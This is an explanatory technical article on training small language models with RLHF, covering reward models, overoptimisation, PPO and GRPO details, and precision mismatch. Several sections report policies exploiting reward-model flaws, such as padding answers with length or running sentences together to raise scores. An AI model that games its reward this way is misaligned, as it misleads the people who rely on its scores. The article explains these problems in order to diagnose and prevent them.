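Razin and colleagues proved that the minimum time for the policy to improve by a given amount grows as the variance of the scores falls. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, that minimum becomes ten times longer. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't really fix this, because the reward model still separates only responses the policy seldom writes. A reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training with some imperfect reward models produced better policies than training with the true reward.

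A benchmark is useful for ruling out bad reward models. To choose among the rest, a developer can use each one to score a few hundred of the policy's responses, check that the scores vary, and then do a short training run with it.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation happens because the policy learns to write whatever scores highly, including responses that the reward model overrates. To measure the effect, researchers need to know the real quality of thousands of responses at every stage of training, which would take many human judgements.

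Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a model in place of humans. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They could then compare the proxy and gold scores at any point.

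The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas described the gold score closely:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how much real improvement the policy gets at first, and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable as the responses change. If random noise were the proxy's only fault, quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data.

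For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With invented values of 0.5 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the peak gain is 0.68, at a KL divergence of 7.4. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.20, the peak gain rises to 0.90 and moves to a divergence of 20, so a modest improvement in the reward model allows a much longer run.

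The experiments led to several findings that matter for small models:

- **Reward model size:** $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew, while $\alpha$ hardly changed in reinforcement learning. A small reward model therefore gives useful guidance at first but needs an earlier stop. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters learned almost nothing.
- **Data:** with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped all of them, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Going through the same data four times did not help.
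- **Policy size:** a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it was better to begin with. Both peaked at almost the same divergence, so a small policy is no safer from overoptimisation than a larger one.
- **KL penalty:** the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might change this.

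Real runs may go wrong sooner than those in the experiment, because the gold model is more consistent than people are and the experiment can't detect cases where the labels don't reflect what people want.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with their 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain followed that rule exactly, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise it by only 12%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The pattern also held with noisy labels. However, they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so they have not shown that the rule holds when a policy is trained.

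Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

### Retraining and ensembles

One remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons during the run. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. In the first invented example, retraining once, halfway through, would add 0.47 to the gain of 0.68. This is a best case because it assumes each new reward model is as good as the first and every round starts afresh.

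Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. The program uses their average or lowest score, so a response that exploits a fault in just one of them gains little. Small reward models make this practical, since five with 0.6 billion parameters each take up 6 GB at 16 bits, less than half as much as one with 7 billion. But *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites work showing that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it, because the members often make the same mistakes. For example, if the annotators tended to prefer longer answers, every member will have learned to give longer answers higher scores.

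### Longer answers

Length is the best-studied of these shared mistakes. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO on Llama 7B with three sets of preferences: the WebGPT comparisons, Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and dialogues with synthetic labels. To separate length from quality, they grouped responses whose lengths were within 20 tokens of each other and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

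| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers. The result was better on Stack Exchange, partly because the answers there were already close to the length limit.

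For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to responses of a set length. The formula did about as well as the learned reward model. The language models that judged the responses may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight SFT responses won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those responses were longer than the ones trained for length. The KL penalty seems to have helped by preventing padding and repetition, since the win rate on dialogue fell from 64% to 51% without it.

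The preference data favoured length only slightly. In WebGPT, annotators chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs and relied heavily on a minority of easy ones, in which annotators usually preferred the longer answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a similar reliance on length in DPO, which was stronger in smaller models.

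Researchers have proposed many corrections:

- **Changing the data:** Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. Adding pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different question worked better there, halving the correlation with length without reducing accuracy.
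- **Subtracting a penalty:** the program deducts a fixed amount for each character or token. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses 0.001 per character as a baseline, so 500 extra characters cost half a point.
- **Estimating the bias:** locally weighted regression works out the typical score for responses of each length and subtracts it, so that a response competes only with others of similar length.
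- **Separating length from quality:** a method called ODIN trains the reward model to give two scores, one for quality and one for length, and drops the length score during reinforcement learning.
- **Adjusting to the question:** *CoLD* (2025) describes a method that separates the two scores and then recombines them according to the prompt, since some questions do need long answers.

A length penalty is the easiest to add, but it can cause new problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1, deducting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Multiple-choice results stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

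These penalties were heavy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 4-point gap corresponds to a 98% chance of being preferred, so cutting 100 tokens could outweigh almost any difference in quality. A lighter penalty might do less damage, but Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for such biases and found that none had enough evidence behind it to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. They recommend testing a correction on responses from the policy trained with it, and measuring confidence, flattery and correctness as well as length.

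## Why is the reinforcement learning step hard to get right?

Reinforcement learning is hard to get right because it can fail while the program runs normally and the reward rises. PPO compares probabilities from several models, and small errors in any of them distort training. Simpler algorithms such as GRPO have no critic and fewer settings, and current libraries handle much of the remaining work. The developer still has to set the KL penalty, check that responses end properly and read samples of the output.

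### One PPO update

PPO works through a batch of prompts in six steps:

1. **Sample.** The policy writes a response to each prompt, and the program records the probability of every token.
2. **Score.** The reward model's score for each response counts as a reward for the last token.
3. **Subtract the KL penalty.** The program deducts it token by token, as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's.
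4. **Estimate advantages.** The program turns the critic's predictions into an advantage for each token, which measures how much better things turned out than the critic expected.
5. **Form the ratio and clip it.** The program divides each token's probability under the current policy by its recorded probability, and limits how much a large change can count.
6. **Update.** The optimiser adjusts the policy and the critic. It usually repeats steps 5 and 6 a few times on the same batch before the policy writes new responses.

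The advantage in step 4 comes from changes in the critic's prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$ and $V_t$ is the critic's prediction just before that token. If the prediction rises from 1.0 to 1.4 when the policy writes a reassuring word, $\delta_t$ is 0.4. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much each $\delta_t$ counts towards earlier tokens. At the common value of 0.95, a $\delta$ from 20 tokens later has 36% of its full weight. A lower $\lambda$ relies more on the critic, which helps only if the critic is accurate.

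The clipped objective for one token is

$$L_t = \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

and the optimiser tries to make it larger. With $\varepsilon$ at its usual 0.2, clipping limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. The table follows one token that had a probability of 10% when the policy wrote it.

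| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 11% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Pushes its probability up |
| +2 | 13% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| +2 | 7% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Pushes its probability up |
| −2 | 9% | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | Pushes its probability down |
| −2 | 7% | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
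| −2 | 13% | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Pushes its probability down |

In the second and fifth rows, the probability has already moved far enough in the right direction. The objective is then constant, so the token no longer affects the update. In the third and sixth rows, the probability has moved in the wrong direction, and taking the minimum allows the update to correct it.

On the first pass through a batch, the policy hasn't changed yet, so every ratio should be exactly 1. Any other value at this point means the software has a bug.

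### Which details matter

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) is the best public account of these details for small models. It reproduces OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and four random seeds for each. The models are old now, but the algorithm has not changed. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

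They list 25 details, but tested only one of them by training with and without it.

| Choice | What Huang and colleagues did | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | Shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0 | No comparison |
| Reward whitening | Optionally divided the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation | Shorter summaries and a lower win rate, but similar quality at equal length |
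| KL coefficient | 0.05 in every run | Two 1-billion-parameter runs still overoptimised |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ for all models and stages | No comparison |
| Critic initialisation | Started from a copy of the reward model | No comparison |
| End of text | Gave a fixed score of −1 to unfinished responses | No comparison, but the models learned to stop |
| Padding side | Padded prompts on the left for generation | Average score changed by about 0.0005 |
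| Dropout | Switched off | No comparison |

The study shows that this combination usually works, but it provides less evidence about how much each part contributes. The argument for most of the choices is based on how the algorithm works.

End-of-text handling is one example of why this step is hard to get right. A model ends a finished response with a special end-of-text token, and the reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at that token. In one response from a 1-billion-parameter model, the reward model's output was 0.65 at the end-of-text token but between about −7 and 0.24 at the earlier tokens shown. A program that reads the score one position too early therefore trains on a meaningless number. If the response has no end-of-text token, there is no valid score, so Huang and colleagues substituted −1.

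A related fault can start during supervised fine-tuning. Programs pad short texts to a common length and ignore the padding tokens in training. If the program also uses the end-of-text token as padding, it may ignore the real one too, so the model never learns to stop. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for GRPO in the TRL library, says the trainer uses the end-of-text token as padding if the tokenizer has no padding token. This is harmless if the program keeps the first end-of-text token and ignores only what follows it, but a developer should check.

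**Dropout** randomly switches off parts of a model during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability each time the program computes it, so the ratios are not 1 on the first pass and the KL penalty is unreliable.

**The critic and the learning rate** affect each other. A critic that starts with a random output layer makes useless predictions, and the policy learns from advantages calculated with them. OpenRLHF can start the critic as a copy of the reward model, and it can also keep the policy frozen at first while the critic learns. Huang and colleagues' single learning rate for everything is not a universal rule. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the critic, which is 18 times higher.

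The KL penalty failed to keep two of the 1-billion-parameter runs close to the reference model, and their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85. At a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty took 2.5 and 4.25 points off their rewards, yet they ended with higher total rewards than the other runs. The policies had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

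A weak reward model probably contributed to these failures. The 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger ones. Anyone watching only the reward would have picked these two runs as the best, but checking the KL divergence or reading a few summaries would have revealed the problem. Other runs with the same settings did not fail this way, so one successful run is weak evidence that a recipe is reliable.

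### When two programs disagree about probabilities

PPO's ratio assumes that the recorded probabilities come from the policy that the trainer is updating. This assumption fails when a separate engine such as vLLM generates the responses, because the engine and the trainer can compute different probabilities for the same token.

The difference comes from rounding. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the order of additions can change the result. If every step rounds to BF16, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. The two programs split up their calculations differently, and the discrepancies build up from layer to layer.

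Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but a few are large. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that for some tokens in a 32-billion-parameter model, vLLM computed a probability of 1 and the trainer computed a probability of 0.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch on Qwen3-1.7B. It introduces VeXact, a generation engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compares it with vLLM in GRPO runs on maths with a verifiable reward. With vLLM, the trainer can either recompute the old probability for the ratio or use the value that vLLM recorded.

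| Generation engine | Old probability | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | The two are identical | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM | Recomputed by the trainer | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to near 0 after about 1,665 |
| vLLM | Recorded by vLLM | Fell to about 0.4 |

Recomputing makes the ratio start at 1, as it should, but treats the responses as if the trainer's version of the policy had generated them. Using vLLM's values corrects the ratio, but the optimiser still improves the trainer's version of the model, and vLLM's version may not improve with it. In the first ten steps of a separate test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to that indicated by their advantages with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

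The usual warning signs may not reveal this. With recomputed probabilities, two standard estimates of how far the policy had moved stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

The mismatch can also stop a model from learning anything. In Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026), the reward for Qwen3-0.6B was simply the negative of the response's length, so the best policy was to stop immediately. Whether the model learned this within 100 steps depended on the number formats and the learning rate:

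| Trainer's stored weights | Trainer's arithmetic | vLLM | Learning rate | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 32-bit | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |

In the second row, making the trainer more precise than vLLM caused the failure. The probabilities from the two typically differed by about 8%, and larger gaps pushed some ratios past the 20% limit. PPO's clipping rule then ignored those tokens as if the policy had moved too far, although it had hardly moved. Hugging Face calls this "phantom clipping". The setup in the fifth row probably failed because most updates at a low learning rate are too small to change a BF16 weight, which is the problem PocketRL's stored remainders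 address.

### Corrections for the mismatch

One solution is to reduce the rounding error. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace the mismatch to rounding in BF16 and recommend FP16, another 16-bit format with steps eight times finer. FP16 covers a narrower range of values, so very large or very small numbers can cause errors that BF16 avoids.

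Most other corrections use importance sampling, which weights each token's contribution by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the engine's. If vLLM gave a token 50% and the trainer gives it 40%, the weight is 0.8. If vLLM gave it 1% and the trainer gives it 10%, the weight is 10. Large weights are as harmful here as with stale rollouts, so Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling, which caps them. Masked importance sampling discards tokens with extreme weights instead.

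The same methods can be applied to a whole response by multiplying the weights of all its tokens. This accounts for differences that build up over the response, but the product can become very large or very small. If all 300 tokens in a reply had a weight of 1.01, the reply's weight would be about 20. In practice, many of the differences cancel out.

In the Qwen3-1.7B experiment, capping token weights and also rejecting whole responses with too much accumulated mismatch came close to matching VeXact. The thresholds came from earlier work, and there is no general rule for choosing them. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that scheduling the learning rate is enough to fix the problem.

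A fixed cap also treats tokens unevenly. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same numerical disagreement changes the weight of an uncertain token much more. A disagreement that doubles the odds against a token gives it a weight of about 1.01 if the trainer's probability is 99%, and 1.9 if it is 10%. Their method uses a tighter cap for tokens the model is confident about. They tested it on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models are most affected by the mismatch because a rounding error can change which parameters they use.

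Most models below 8 billion parameters are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. Yu and colleagues found only small differences in a dense model, but Qwen3-1.7B, which is also dense, collapsed. Both results can be true because rare large differences can do damage over 1,600 steps with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. A chat run of a few hundred steps with short replies is at less risk, but the correction adds very little overhead, so there is no reason to leave it off.

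### Training without a critic

REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. It doesn't need a critic, but it does need a baseline to decide whether a score is good. The leave-one-out version generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the average of the others. GRPO compares each score with the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

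$$A_i^{\text{leave-one-out}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses. Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1.

| Rollout | Score | Average of the others | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1 |
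| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1 |

The GRPO column uses a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. (Programs that divide by $G-1$ for the standard deviation get advantages of ±0.87.) GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a good opening counts as bad if the ending is bad. PPO's critic can in principle distinguish the opening from the ending.

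If all four rollouts score 0, each score equals the average and every advantage is 0. The group teaches the model nothing, although generating it cost as much as any other. The same happens if all four score 1. With a verifiable reward and eight rollouts per prompt, the chance of this depends on how often the model succeeds:

| Success rate per rollout | Groups with eight equal scores |
|---|---|
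| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 66% |

A small model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs about 100 rollouts, on average, to produce one useful group. Larger groups only partly help, since 53% of groups would still contain no success even with 64 rollouts each. Using easier prompts or doing more supervised fine-tuning first would usually be a better use of the compute.

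A learned reward model rarely gives exactly equal scores, but GRPO can magnify small differences between them. It divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. If the small gaps are just noise in the reward model, GRPO trains on that noise as strongly as it would on real differences. For the first set of scores, leave-one-out REINFORCE would give advantages of only about ±0.007. In TRL, the developer can switch off the division or use the standard deviation of the whole batch.

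Leave-one-out REINFORCE and GRPO also treat the KL penalty differently. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, leave-one-out REINFORCE, like PPO, subtracts the penalty from the score before computing advantages. GRPO adds it to the objective as a separate term, which the optimiser works on directly.

GRPO can use PPO's clipping rule, but by default TRL updates the policy only once per batch, so there is normally nothing to clip. Clipping becomes important when the program reuses responses or trains on old ones. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) concludes that clipping then matters much more for GRPO than importance sampling does.

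### How much work is left for the developer

The table compares the three methods in a run with a learned reward, leaving out the generation engine's copy of the policy.

| | PPO | Leave-one-out REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Policy, critic, reward model, reference model | Policy, reward model, reference model | The same three |
| Main settings | Policy and critic learning rates, KL coefficient, $\lambda$, clipping ranges, weight of the critic's loss, passes per batch | Learning rate, KL coefficient, rollouts per prompt | Learning rate, KL coefficient, rollouts per prompt, score scaling |
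| Signals to watch | Reward, KL divergence, response length, share of clipped tokens, critic's error | Reward, KL divergence, response length, spread of scores | The same, plus the share of groups with equal scores |

Dropping the critic saves memory and the work of initializing it properly and keeping it accurate. Four of the 14 PPO settings that Huang and colleagues list exist only because of the critic. Lambert says in *Reinforcement Learning* that many of these algorithms can be tuned to suit a given task and that data matters most to the result. That is a good reason for a small team to start with a simpler algorithm.

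Libraries now take care of much of the engineering:

- **TRL** lets the developer name a policy, a reward model and a dataset, and runs GRPO with them in a few lines of code. It logs the signals above and corrects for the mismatch with vLLM by default, discarding any response whose overall weight exceeds 3. Hugging Face's *TRL* marks its PPO trainer as experimental and does not list vLLM support for it, so PPO in TRL is likely to be slow.
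- **verl** keeps track of three versions of the policy: the one that generated the responses, the trainer's version at the start of the update and the current one. verl can therefore correct for mismatch and stale rollouts separately from PPO's clipping.
- **OpenRLHF** distributes PPO's four models across GPUs and copies new weights to vLLM after each update. It also scales rewards and advantages, starts the critic from the reward model, and includes truncated importance sampling.

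The default settings in training libraries may not suit RLHF. TRL's GRPO trainer sets the KL coefficient to 0, so a developer who adds a learned reward model and changes nothing else has no KL penalty to limit overoptimisation. The trainer also cuts responses off at 256 tokens by default, which is too short for many chat replies. The log records the share of responses that reached the limit.

To detect mismatch, Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a page from another library's manual, recommends tracking the effective sample size. This is the share of responses that still contribute after weighting:

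$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\big]}$$

where $w$ is a response's weight. If ten responses all have a weight of 1, the result is 1. If one of them has a weight of 11 instead, it falls to 0.31, because that response now dominates the update.

Hugging Face's length test is also a cheap way to check a new set-up. The reward is the negative of the response's length, so within 100 training steps a working program should teach even a 0.6-billion-parameter model to end its responses almost immediately. If it doesn't, the software or the settings are at fault, and the developer can find the problem before paying for labels or a full run.

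## How small can a model be and still benefit?

RLHF has improved models with about 1 billion parameters, as rated by human judges. The evidence is much weaker below 500 million. In a 2026 study of fifteen runs on models of 70 to 410 million parameters, PPO significantly raised the reward in only three runs, all on the two largest models. This doesn't establish a minimum size, because the smallest models also tend to have a poor starting point and a weak reward model, and their training software can fail without warning.

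### A small model that people preferred to GPT-3

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), models trained on human preferences wrote better summaries than models ten times larger with only supervised training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained InstructGPT to follow general instructions at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Their labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version's responses to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger at 175 billion. People who had not labelled any training data had similar preferences.

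GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, although adding examples to its prompt did not reverse labellers' preference for InstructGPT. Part of InstructGPT's advantage also came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labellers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with examples, the SFT models and the models trained with reinforcement learning (PPO), so reinforcement learning added some benefit beyond SFT.

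However, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of every size, including the small one, with a reward model and a critic of 6 billion parameters each. By the usual estimate of PPO's memory use, the run with the 1.3-billion-parameter policy would need about 131 GB, compared with 47 GB if all four models in the run had 1.3 billion parameters. The result shows that a small policy can benefit from RLHF, but not that a small reward model is good enough to train it.

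TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to test whether models repeat common falsehoods. The larger InstructGPT models gave more truthful answers than GPT-3 models of the same size, but the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than its GPT-3 counterpart.

### What small models lose

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They compared each model's accuracy before and after RLHF on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language. RLHF made the small models less capable, an effect the paper calls a severe "alignment tax". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed about the same when it contained some.

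Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers still judged models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, more than fifty times smaller than the largest, to be better after RLHF. A developer might accept lower benchmark scores for this improvement if the model only has to chat, but might not if it also has to answer factual questions.

The setup favoured the large models. Almost all the preference data came from responses by 52-billion-parameter models, and a small model's responses look quite different. The benchmarks listed the possible answers in the prompt, a format that tends to lower small models' scores. Training was also less stable for the small models, so some runs ended early.

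*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) found a similar pattern without any reinforcement learning, by giving each model a prompt that described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In tests of models with extra training on code, the prompt made the small ones significantly worse and those with 13 and 52 billion parameters better. On another test, Lambada, it lowered scores slightly at every size. Some of the loss that Bai and colleagues measured may therefore come from the assistant format, which small models handle badly, rather than from RLHF.

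Large models can lose ability too. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO lowered their 175-billion-parameter model's scores on several public datasets. They largely fixed this by mixing pretraining text into the updates, with eight pretraining examples for every rollout.

A cheaper remedy is to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared several methods and found that this one gave the best trade-off between reward and lost ability:

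$$\theta_{\text{average}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 keeps the RLHF model, and an $\alpha$ of 0 restores the model from before RLHF. Averaging needs no further training, so the developer can try several values and only has to run the evaluations. If RLHF trained a single LoRA adapter, multiplying the adapter's contribution by $\alpha$ has the same effect. The paper also found that the loss grew as the reward rose, which is another reason to stop early.

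### Fifteen runs below 500 million parameters

Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) ran the most systematic test at very small sizes, in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*. They used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and SmolLM2 models with 135 and 360 million. They trained each model to continue simple children's stories (TinyStories), news articles (CNN/DailyMail) and Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103).

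Each of the fifteen combinations involved SFT on 10,000 examples, then training a reward model the same size as the policy, and then 250 steps of PPO with 32 rollouts per step. Together, the experiments took about 16 GPU-hours on two RTX A6000s. That would cost about $16 even at the average price of an A100, so GPU time is no obstacle at this scale. But the runs were short, with 8,000 rollouts each, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT.

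The program labelled the pairs without human input. It used a passage of real text as the preferred response and made the rejected one by cutting the passage off halfway, shuffling its sentences, or replacing it with a passage from a different example. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to detect unfinished, disordered or off-topic text, which is useful but much simpler than judging which of two good replies a person would choose.

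Haque and colleagues traced failed training to three faults.

Some versions of the software marked the LoRA adapter as untrainable when they loaded it for PPO. The policy still generated responses and the program still computed a loss, but the weights never changed. A sign of this fault is that the KL divergence from the reference model stays at exactly zero. Merging the SFT adapter into the model's weights and attaching a new adapter for PPO fixes it.

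Using BF16 on models with fewer than 200 million parameters, Haque and colleagues saw PPO's probability ratios rise above a million in the first few steps. They switched the whole PPO stage to 32-bit numbers, which is practical for models this small.

The paper attributes this to rounding of the two similar log-probabilities that the program subtracts to get the ratio, but that can't be the full explanation. For log-probabilities near −10, BF16 rounding could change the ratio by at most about 6%, while a ratio of a million requires the two log-probabilities to differ by 13.8. Either larger errors entered earlier in the calculation or the program had another fault.

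A few very high or low rewards can produce updates so large that the policy starts to write nonsense. To prevent this, the program rescales the rewards in each batch and limits them to three standard deviations from the average. It also skips any small batch whose average ratio exceeds 5, and restores the last saved weights if an update produces invalid numbers. Restoring the weights prevents a crash, but does not correct a policy that writes badly with valid weights.

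All fifteen runs finished with these fixes in place, but the evidence for each fix is thin because Haque and colleagues tested them only on the 70-million-parameter model with children's stories. With the frozen adapter, the reward didn't change. When they unfroze the adapter but used no reference model, training failed on the first small batch. With all the fixes, training completed 250 steps but didn't help the model, whose reward ended 0.075 lower than it began.

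### Does fluency decide the result?

Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO helps a small model, regardless of its parameter count, if the SFT model is already fluent and the reward model scores good responses higher than bad ones. They measure fluency by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They recommend PPO when the SFT model's perplexity is below 20, expect little benefit between 20 and 50, and advise against it above 50.

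The table lists the fifteen runs in order of perplexity. The reward scale differs between runs, so only the win rates are comparable.

| Model | Text | SFT perplexity | Change in reward | Estimated win rate over SFT | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | Stories | 5.3 | +0.724 | 59.7% | Gain |
| Pythia-410M | Stories | 6.5 | +1.355 | 59.9% | Gain |
| SmolLM2-135M | Stories | 7.0 | +0.226 | 53.0% | No |
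| SmolLM2-360M | News | 12.7 | −0.001 | 50.0% | No |
| Pythia-160M | Stories | 13.5 | +0.238 | 52.8% | No |
| Pythia-410M | News | 16.2 | −0.259 | 45.9% | No |
| SmolLM2-360M | Wikipedia | 16.7 | +0.272 | 56.5% | Gain |
| SmolLM2-135M | News | 18.8 | −0.194 | 47.1% | No |
| SmolLM2-135M | Wikipedia | 24.4 | +0.015 | 50.3% | No |
| Pythia-410M | Wikipedia | 25.4 | −1.043 | 39.9% | Loss |
| Pythia-160M | News | 29.4 | −0.198 | 45.6% | No |
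| Pythia-70M | Stories | 51.4 | −0.075 | 48.6% | No |
| Pythia-160M | Wikipedia | 53.5 | +0.044 | 50.5% | No |
| Pythia-70M | News | 70.3 | −0.187 | 45.7% | No |
| Pythia-70M | Wikipedia | 115.1 | −0.062 | 48.6% | No |

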